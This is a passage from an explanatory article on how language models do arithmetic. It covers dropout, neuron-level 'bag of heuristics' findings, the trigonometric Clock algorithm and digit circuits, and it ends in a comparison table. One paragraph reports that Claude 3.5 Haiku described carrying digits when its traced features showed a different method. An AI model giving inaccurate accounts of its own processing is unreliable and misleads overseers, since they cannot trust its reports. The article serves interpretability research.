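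Dropout also fails the evidence test. In a network with n neurons, every mask has probability 1/2^n both before and after training. If a thinned network predicts an example badly, training changes its parameters, and with them every other thinned network that uses the same connections, but its share of the average stays the same. In a Bayesian mixture, evidence would change only the weights of the hypotheses. Learning the dropout rate makes little difference, because *Concrete Dropout* learns one rate for a whole layer and can't favor a particular combination of neurons within it.

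A network trained with dropout could still contain two rival rules, such as "add two" and "double", but random masks make it hard to maintain any rule that needs many particular neurons. If each neuron is kept half of the time, a mechanism that needs ten neurons is intact in only one thinned network in 1,024. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots with five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs all fifty. If people stand for neurons, the fifty-person plot survives intact in about one in 10^15 masks, while at least one of the five-person plots survives in 27% of them.

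Dropout therefore favors small features that are useful in many combinations. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to reconstruct images of digits, one with dropout and one without. Neurons in the network without dropout had no recognizable function on their own, while those in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. A stroke detector is a fragment because it narrows down which digit an image shows but doesn't identify it. Hinton and colleagues also describe naive Bayes as an extreme case of dropout. Naive Bayes trains each input feature to predict the answer separately, then multiplies the predictions. Each thinned network is a complete predictor made from a different selection of the same fragments.

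### Dropout in language models

Large language models are often trained without dropout, including the 7-billion-parameter model in which McGrath and colleagues found self-repair. The leading developers publish too little about their training to show whether their current models use dropout.

Dropout helps less when data are plentiful, which is a good reason to leave it out. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on between 100 and 50,000 MNIST images. Dropout didn't help with the smallest sets, because the network could memorize them despite the noise. The benefit rose as the dataset grew, then declined as overfitting became less of a problem. On a set of about 200,000 news articles, dropout reduced the classification error only from 31.05% to 29.62%. Language models train on far more text than this and usually see most of it only a few times, so they have less to gain from dropout.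 If such a model behaves like an ensemble, dropout often can't be the cause, because many language models are trained without it.

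## How can a language model do arithmetic by adding up heuristics?

Some neurons in language models narrow down the answer to an arithmetic problem, much as the stroke detectors in Srivastava and colleagues' dropout network each narrow down which digit an image shows. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 with a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn, or by recalling answers from their training text. They concluded that the models do something in between, adding up the effects of many simple rules, or heuristics, each of which raises the logits of some possible answers. They call this a bag of heuristics.

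The experiments used four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Each prompt was a four-token addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division problem, such as "226 - 68 =". The answer also had to be a single token, which in Llama 3 limits it to numbers up to about 1,000. The model therefore had to produce the answer in one step, without writing out any work.

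On problems with numbers from 0 to 300, Llama 3 8B averaged 95% accuracy, Llama 3 70B 88%, Pythia 43% and GPT-J 37%. Pythia solved 4% of the subtraction problems. Nikankin and colleagues looked mainly at problems that a model answered correctly, so their results for Pythia and GPT-J apply mainly to the minority of problems that these models solved. The details below are for Llama 3 8B unless stated otherwise.

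### Finding the circuit

To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the activity of every component. Then they ran "226 - 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with its saved activity. If that component matters, 158 should become less likely or 38 more likely. They scored the effect as

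½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it. If the replacement cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½ × (4 + 2) = 3.

The components with large effects form a simple circuit. The first feed-forward layer adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Linear classifiers could read the answer accurately only at that last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

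To check that this circuit is enough, they fixed every component outside the circuit at its average activity. They then divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, and rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component fixed at its average scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96. Multiplication was the hardest operation to isolate, needing 20 attention heads to reach 0.90, while six were enough for scores of 0.96 to 0.98 on the other three operations.

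A score of 0.96 shows that the circuit keeps the correct answer's logit close to the highest logit, but not that it gets 96% of the problems right or matches the model's accuracy. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20. The ratio is 0.95, but the model gives the wrong answer. Adding 80 to every logit would raise the ratio to 0.99 without changing any probability.

About 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for a high score, for a total of 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. The sets for any two operations share, on average, 54% of their combined neurons. With numbers from 0 to 300 there are about 90,000 addition problems, so the model can't be using a separate neuron to store each answer.

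### How a neuron acts as a rule

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + …

The activation a_n depends on the input, while the output vector v_n is fixed. A neuron therefore works like an if-then rule, with its firing pattern as the condition and v_n as the effect.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to find when it fires. To find its effect, they converted its output vector directly into logits, as if no later layers followed. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another, in the last layer, fires on addition problems with results in the 250s, and the ten numbers whose logits it raises most are 250 to 259.

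Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. Indirect heuristics respond to only one of the two numbers, and their vectors often have no obvious connection to the answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 fires when the first number is small, but the numbers whose scores it raises most include 922, 169 and 322. Later layers probably use its output, so the bag has some order, with some rules depending on earlier ones.

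A neuron can respond to the size of a result before the model has computed the exact result. To detect that 226 − 68 is above 150, it needs only a weighted sum, with a positive weight on the first number and a negative weight on the second, and a threshold at 150. Each neuron in the Llama models multiplies two such sums, so in principle one could set the lower limit of a range and the other the upper limit. Rules about the last digit need different information, such as the signal from the early neuron that fires for numbers ending in 8.

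The rules fall into five types:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies between two limits | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result has 1 in the hundreds place and 8 in the units place |
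| Equal operands | The two numbers are the same | 68 − 68, where the rule favors 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four particular numbers (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

To match neurons to rules, Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems that satisfy a rule and compared them with an equally long list of problems on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, they ranked the problems by how much the neuron raised the correct answer's logit. They counted a match if the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

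That percentage depends on the threshold, which is much easier to reach for broad rules. A neuron that fired at random would overlap with the rule "the first number ends in 8" by about 10%, but with "the first number is even" by about 50%, because a tenth of numbers end in 8 and half are even. Nikankin and colleagues also had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating the errors by hand.

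In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar neurons by a different method. They estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the model's answer on each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For every last digit, at least one neuron's contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums at least 90% of the time. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 did so 99.8% of the time.

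These neurons also fire on ordinary text. Automatically generated descriptions of them mostly mention dates, lists or numbers in general. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 in passages about US presidents. The model seems to do arithmetic with neurons that also help it predict other numbers.

### Adding up the rules for 226 − 68

An example with invented rules and strengths shows how such rules can produce an answer. Suppose every answer from 0 to 999 starts with a logit of 0, and three rules each add 2 to the logits of the answers they favor:

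- The answer is from 150 to 179.
- The answer is from 140 to 164.
- The answer ends in 8.

The correct answer, 158, satisfies all three rules, so its logit is 6. Another 17 answers satisfy two rules, 118 satisfy one, and 864 satisfy none. Softmax gives 158 a probability of

e^6 / (e^6 + 17e^4 + 118e^2 + 864) = 403 / 3,068 ≈ 13%

This probability is low, but it is more than seven times that of any other answer. If each rule adds 4 instead of 2, the probability of 158 rises to about 74%.

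No single rule can pick out 158. "Ends in 8" leaves 100 answers tied, and "from 140 to 164" leaves 25. All three rules are true of the correct answer, so they don't compete the way "add two" and "double" do. The answer 168 gets some probability because it satisfies two of the rules, even though no part of the system has calculated it.

### Removing and swapping neurons

If the neurons implement these rules, removing a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 correctly answered problems that satisfied it and 100 that didn't. When they set all of the rule's neurons to zero, accuracy on the problems that satisfied it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the other problems fell less.

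They give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Many neurons don't fire on every problem that satisfies their rule. Each problem also satisfies several rules, so the others can make up for the loss. In the invented example with boosts of 4, removing "ends in 8" leaves 158 tied with 14 other answers at about 6% each. Two more rules of the same strength, "the answer is even" and "the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5", would together also imply that the answer ends in 8. With all five rules, 158 would have a probability of about 92%, and removing "ends in 8" would lower it only to 79%.

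In another experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons whose rules applied to the particular problem being tested. For 226 − 68, these would include neurons for "the first number is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. So the rules predict which neurons matter for a given problem. This is weaker evidence that the rules explain the whole calculation, because neurons whose rules don't apply are probably less active, and removing an inactive neuron changes little.

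Replacing the activity of a group of neurons with its activity on another problem is a more specific test than removing it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one position. While Llama 3 8B was working on 347 + 231, which is 578, they replaced the activity of the units-digit neurons with those neurons' activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model then answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

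In that model, such swaps in addition problems gave exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, they worked only 15% to 33.5% of the time. These experiments excluded problems that involve carrying. The groups were also much larger than those of Nikankin and colleagues, and about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them. Even so, a group that can change one digit without changing the others supplies only part of the answer.

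### Why some answers are wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail because too few rules apply to a problem, or because the ones that apply are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower, so each neuron contributed less on average.

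Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the main cause of errors is weak support for the correct answer. But the difference was small, and they didn't measure the support for the wrong answer the model gave, which could be just as important. If the rules add 6 to the logit of 158 and 6.5 to that of 148, the model will answer 148, even if 6 would have been enough on another problem.

### How the rules develop during training

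The model might have first learned arithmetic in some other way and later replaced that method with heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the last step, 143,000. They found that the final set of heuristics built up gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, the neurons that already followed their final heuristics accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total effect on average. The rest came from heuristics that later disappeared or lost their importance.

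They found no competing method. At every checkpoint, removing just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. If another mechanism had been producing the answers, the model should still have gotten many of them right. But the earliest checkpoint was 16% of the way through training, and the test used only problems that the model could solve at that point. An earlier method could have developed and disappeared before then. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic, so it provides only weak evidence about how models that calculate well learned to do so.

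### Symbols, word problems and code

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) found early evidence that some arithmetic components are used for more than prompts like "226 - 68 =". It ranked the 4,096 entries in the output of a GPT-J feed-forward layer by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 were the same whether the problem used digits or number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

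*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The form of a problem can greatly affect accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in Python, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

They ranked the neurons by importance separately for each form. The top-ranked neurons overlapped most across forms, especially the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the support for the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of that support.

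They then looked for calculations that a model got right in one form but wrong in another. For example, it might answer 158 to the Python version of 226 − 68 but 148 to the symbolic version. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the correct run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

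Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from different circuits. The result shows that the shared neurons can produce the correct answer in either form. But because both runs use the same numbers, they have the same correct answer, and the transplant may simply carry that finished answer into the failed run. The original error could have happened earlier, for example when attention heads copied the numbers to the last position.

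The neurons also don't match exactly the same rules in every form. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched an identical set of rule types in all three forms, though 53.9% did for addition. Many of the others matched partly. For example, a neuron might match a range rule and a remainder rule in symbols but only the range rule in code. On average, any two forms shared about three quarters of a neuron's rule types.

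Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition neurons to answer calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred part of the model's activity from "6+8=" into a different question about months, the model usually answered February. They traced the additions to 28 neurons in one layer, which also handle weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Feucht and colleagues interpret the neurons as parts of a trigonometric algorithm, which is the main alternative to the bag-of-heuristics account.

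### Comparing quantities

Researchers have proposed similar accounts of other tasks, including predicting legal moves in the board game Othello. Of these tasks, the closest to arithmetic is comparing quantities with units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The first quantity has the larger number, but the second has the larger unit.

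The correct answer depends on the sum of two differences:

(log r_1 − log r_2) + (log s_1 − log s_2)

Here r_1 and r_2 are the numbers, and s_1 and s_2 are the sizes of the units. A positive total means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero but made many more errors when it was close to zero.

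Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B and metric lengths, the exact total explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 82%. When the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the exact total explained only 2% of the variation, while the cues explained 76%. The model seems to rely on rough rules that work well when they agree but often fail when they conflict.

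They also changed the model's internal activity directly. They found directions in the running total that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced the value along each direction with the value from another question. The model's choice usually changed as expected from the two new values, and more reliably than when they divided the information in other ways.

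This supports the idea that the model combines a part about numbers with a part about units. It doesn't show that the model combines them crudely, because Sasaki and colleagues predicted its choices from the exact sum of the two differences, which is also the correct method. The evidence for crude rules comes from the patterns in the model's preferences. The experiment also changed hundreds of directions at once, so unlike Nikankin and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic, it doesn't show that individual neurons implement the rules.

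### Stronger models and longer calculations

All the models described so far are open and fairly small, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A 2025 analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal run by the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence about a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instead of single neurons, the analysis used features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model.

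Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the result, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to give "near 92". The other combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to give "ends in 5". Claude needs both routes to get 95, because the first gives only an approximate sum and the second gives only the last digit.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also fires in text with no explicit sum. In one scientific citation, it helped the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

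When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was wrong, because it didn't match the features they had traced. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses heuristics or an algorithm.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how those models do arithmetic. Stronger models also do hard calculations in many written steps, which studies of single-token answers don't cover. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that, without written reasoning, models did well at addition but very poorly at multiplication and division. They improved only when they could reason at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. A model that works this way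 could follow a general algorithm in its written steps and still use a bag of heuristics to add the digits within each step.

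## Is the arithmetic a bag of heuristics or an algorithm seen in pieces?

A neuron that raises the scores of even numbers could be a rule of thumb or one part of an exact procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use such a procedure, the Clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found a bag of heuristics. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

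### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked at the running total after the first layer. Parts of it rose and fell in waves that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part rose steadily from 0 to 99, then jumped at 100, as though the model represents three-digit numbers separately. They therefore described each number a by nine quantities:

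B(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A fitted matrix converts these nine quantities into the model's much longer list of values. A cosine and a sine with the same period place the number on a circle. Combining one circle with the steadily rising part gives a helix. The full representation combines four circles with that rising part, so its shape is harder to picture.

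To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on sums like 21 + 59, replaced its representation of 21 with the fitted helix for 36, and measured how much the logit of the new answer, 95, rose. At the best layer, the helix raised that logit by an average of 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real representation of the number. A general-purpose statistical summary with nine components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix had no such effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the effect doesn't come just from having nine adjustable components.

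The helix isn't a complete description of how GPT-J represents numbers. The general-purpose summary did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The choice of periods is also slightly sensitive to how many numbers are analyzed. The wave with period 2 stands out with 360 numbers but not with 361, although later tests showed that the model does use it.

Other models represent numbers in much the same way. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found the same dominant frequencies in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It also reports that strengthening the wave structure can reduce arithmetic errors. But these results mainly concern how models store numbers, and either a bag of rules or an algorithm could use numbers stored this way.

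### Adding by turning dials

To add 36 and 59, set each dial to 36 and turn it forward by 59.

| Numbers on the dial | Starts at | Turns by | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The answer is odd and divisible by 5, ends in 5, and is at 95 on the largest dial. 95 and 195 have the same position on all four dials, and the ruler is used to tell them apart. No step carries a 1, because the largest dial turns by the full 59.

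The largest dial might seem to make the others unnecessary. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the 10-dial and on opposite sides of the 2-dial. Suppose each dial adds to the logit of every candidate c the cosine of the angle between c and the dial's pointer:

score(c) = Σ_T cos(2π(95 − c)/T)

Then 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. 195 also scores 4, but the ruler excludes numbers that far away. Among nearby numbers, 85 and 105 have the next-highest score, 3.81, because they match 95 on every dial but the largest. GPT-J makes similar mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but only when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly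 more common on such sums.

Turning a dial requires multiplication, because the new position follows from the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On the 10-dial, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The cosine addition identity gives (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees, the position of 5.

GPT-J doesn't represent numbers precisely enough to add them as lengths along a line, though that method would be easier. A straight line fits its representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Yet when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along that line, they got less than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

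### Tracing the procedure through GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then turn them into the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of all 448, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the two original numbers. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled the helix of the sum and affected the answer mostly through later layers, while the outputs from layer 19 onward acted more directly on the logits.

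They also tested individual neurons and found that GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems with about 1% of its neurons (4,587) active and the rest fixed at their averages. They then replaced the input to each active neuron with a fitted formula made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. With these formulas, the neurons performed roughly 75% as well as the real ones.

This is good evidence that the neurons read from something like a helix. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates the sum by adding angles, because the experimenters included a + b in the formula. The formula can therefore describe neurons that depend on the sum without showing how the model computes it. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for the sum, and they only conjecture that it uses trigonometric identities.

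Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix of the sum accounted for less of the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different trigonometric method, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm "could be one method of an ensemble".

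Feucht and colleagues have since explained part of the missing step for Llama 3.1 8B. The 28 addition neurons they found in layer 18 form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the pointer of its group's dial in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on its activation. When the model was asked what time it would be four hours after 18:00, the combined pushes on the 2-, 5-, 10- and 20-dials pointed to 0, 2, 2 and 2, the correct positions for 22.

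On calendar and clock questions, each of the two weighted sums responds to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The neuron then multiplies the sums, giving the kind of product that the trigonometric identity requires. On ordinary addition, however, both weighted sums in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the mechanism is less clear.

Feucht and colleagues' transplants also gave evidence of the dials. When they copied the sum from a question about months into an addition problem, the model often answered with that sum, but sometimes with the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. These two numbers have the same position on every dial with a period of up to 100. The dials may not control the answer alone, though, since changing the answer through them required boosting their signal tenfold.

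### Are periodic neurons and remainder rules the same neurons?

A neuron with period 2 and a neuron that follows the rule "the answer is even" could be the same neuron. Suppose the input to a neuron is

cos(36° × (n − 8)) − 0.9

where n is the sum, and the neuron outputs zero whenever this is negative. Its input is a smooth wave with a period of 10. Its output is positive only when n ends in 8, since the cosine is 1 there and at most 0.81 for any other last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues matched rules to their activations, so the two teams could describe this neuron differently and both be right.

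Any remainder rule can also be written exactly as a sum of waves. For last digits, the sum needs a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Because every remainder rule can be rewritten this way, doing so doesn't by itself prove anything about the model. Empirically, though, a few periods are enough to describe many neurons.

Some neurons fit both descriptions. Of Feucht and colleagues' two parity neurons, one fires only when both numbers are even, so the sum is even, and the other fires when one number is even and the other is odd, so the sum is odd. Removing just these two neurons shifted probability from the correct answer to neighboring numbers with the wrong parity.

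Other rules don't translate as easily. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for results from 150 to 180 can't depend only on dials with periods of up to 100, or it would also fire for results from 50 to 80. It needs the ruler or a dial with a longer period. Their neurons that fire when the two numbers are equal, or for a few particular results of a division, don't look like dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the top neurons in Llama 3 8B have patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J. Nobody appears to have matched the two kinds of description neuron by neuron across a whole model, so we don't know how many of the rules are parts of dials.

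### Rough size and last digit

The two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 look like a coarse version of the dials. One gives a sum near 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need a separate step for the carry as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the key features on both routes as lookup tables. The feature that turns "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5" is one entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. That doesn't settle whether the method is an algorithm, because people who add in columns use the same memorized table. A table for every pair of last digits has only 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all the two-digit sums in the study.

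Claude reuses this feature in very different texts. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6, and the earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature helps Claude predict that this period will end at minute 45. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards outputting 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows and use the 9 as an intermediate result. A component that does the same job in so many settings is more like a subroutine than a shortcut for one kind of problem.

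Lindsey and colleagues traced these routes in a stand-in that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million easier-to-interpret features. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each explanation as a hypothesis to test in the real model. For addition, swapping the last-digit feature changed the real model's answer as expected.

### Digit by digit

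Baeumel and colleagues describe a different division of the work, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They found such groups in OLMo 2 7B and the Llama models. Swapping one group's activity in OLMo produced exactly the intended answer in 44% to 54% of the addition problems.

They also tested how Llama 3 8B handles carries. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also sent the carry, the answer should become 582. Instead, the probability rose most for answers like 572, which have the new units digit but the old tens digit. This suggests that other neurons handle the carry.

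The result is also hard to explain if the model only combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with a last digit, because the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582, not 572. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to have a separate signal for the tens digit, at least in these problems. But the experiment changed very large groups of neurons, so it can't show which signal kept the tens digit unchanged.

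Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be pieces of these digit circuits. In a small, informal survey, they found a neuron in the units group for even results and one in the hundreds group for results from 900 to 999. Each rule fits its group, since evenness depends only on the units digit and the range 900 to 999 only on the hundreds digit. However, the strongest neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by only about 9% to 20%. One might expect more overlap if the model used the same dials for both, turning them backward to subtract.

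### Parallel algorithms also look like lists of rules

Finding many local rules doesn't rule out an algorithm, because an algorithm that runs in parallel can look just like that. A standard example from circuit complexity, the study of networks of simple logical operations, is an adder that works out every carry at once. For decimal numbers it can use this rule:

A column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and the digits in each column in between add up to at least 9.

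In 347 + 658, the units add up to 15 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry. The hundreds also add up to 9, so the carry reaches the thousands, and the sum is 1,005. The adder checks every pair of columns separately and simultaneously, which takes 6 checks for three-digit numbers and 5,050 for 100-digit numbers. Anyone who examined the checks one at a time would find rules like "the units make at least 10 and the tens make at least 9" and no overall procedure, even though a rule that can be stated in one sentence generates all 5,050 checks.

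A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so longer numbers need a different circuit. In principle, a family of circuits, one for each length, could have nothing in common. It could answer questions that no program can answer, because the right answer could be built in separately for each length. Complexity theorists call a family uniform if one program can generate all its circuits. On this view, an algorithm is a finite description that generates a circuit for every length.

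The same test applies to language models: the local rules are pieces of an algorithm if a short description generates them all, and a bag if they can only be listed. The dials don't clearly pass this test yet. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for their 4,587 neurons, which is a lot for 10,000 sums. The neurons all share one kind of formula, but the account doesn't predict the numbers in it. Feucht and colleagues come closer to a short description, with 28 neurons and six periods, but they describe only one layer. Range rules look more like a bag because each one needs its own limits, such as 150 and 180, unless a simple pattern turns out to generate those limits too.

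### Can the models add longer numbers?

A transformer applies the same parameters to prompts of any length, so its behavior on longer numbers is a direct test of uniformity. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned language models on addition with numbers up to a maximum length, then tested them on slightly longer ones. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got exactly right.

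| Model and longest training numbers | Help with numbers | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Numerical signals | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Numerical signals | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| | Digit positions | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Llama-3.2-1B was 94.4% accurate at the training lengths, but its accuracy on numbers of 18 and 19 digits was zero. An accumulation of random mistakes can't explain this drop. If the model applied one procedure to each digit and made independent random mistakes, its accuracy at the training lengths would imply about 90% accuracy on 19-digit numbers.

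Better internal information about digits didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy on long numbers. The "numerical signals" version of Llama received extra information about each number's value, and its training rewarded internal activity that reflected digits and carries. A linear classifier could read the last digit of the sum from this model's activity 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% with ordinary training (chance is 10%). The model's accuracy on the longest numbers was still only 0.1%.

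The classifier is limited evidence, however. Barman and colleagues tested it only on numbers below 1,000, far shorter than those on which the model failed. It correctly identified the last two digits of the sum only 9.6% of the time (chance is 1%), which means that much of the digit structure was still missing or hard to read. They acknowledge that a model might fail because it can't represent longer numbers properly, not because it lacks a procedure for adding them. The "digit positions" result suggests that representation is part of the problem, because telling Qwen which column each digit belongs to raised its accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%, though it gave no help with carrying.

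Barman and colleagues also gave models a procedure for column addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. The model often reached the right answer without following the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums came with correct steps, and across all lengths its written carries were right about half the time, no better than always guessing the same value. Its extended reasoning mode was off, so this result doesn't show how well models follow a procedure when they can reason at length.

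### Where the readings differ

The failure on longer numbers is evidence against column addition, which repeats the same step for every digit, however many there are. The Clock algorithm with a fixed set of periods would also fail, so the failure doesn't distinguish it from a bag of heuristics. The largest period Kantamneni and Tegmark found is 100, and each additional digit requires a period ten times as large.

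| | Separate rules | Fixed set of dials | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Depends on which rules are weak or missing | Off by 10 | A wrong digit or a missed carry |
| Damage to one part | Hurts the problems that the rule covers | Blurs answers across the whole range | Depends on the step damaged |
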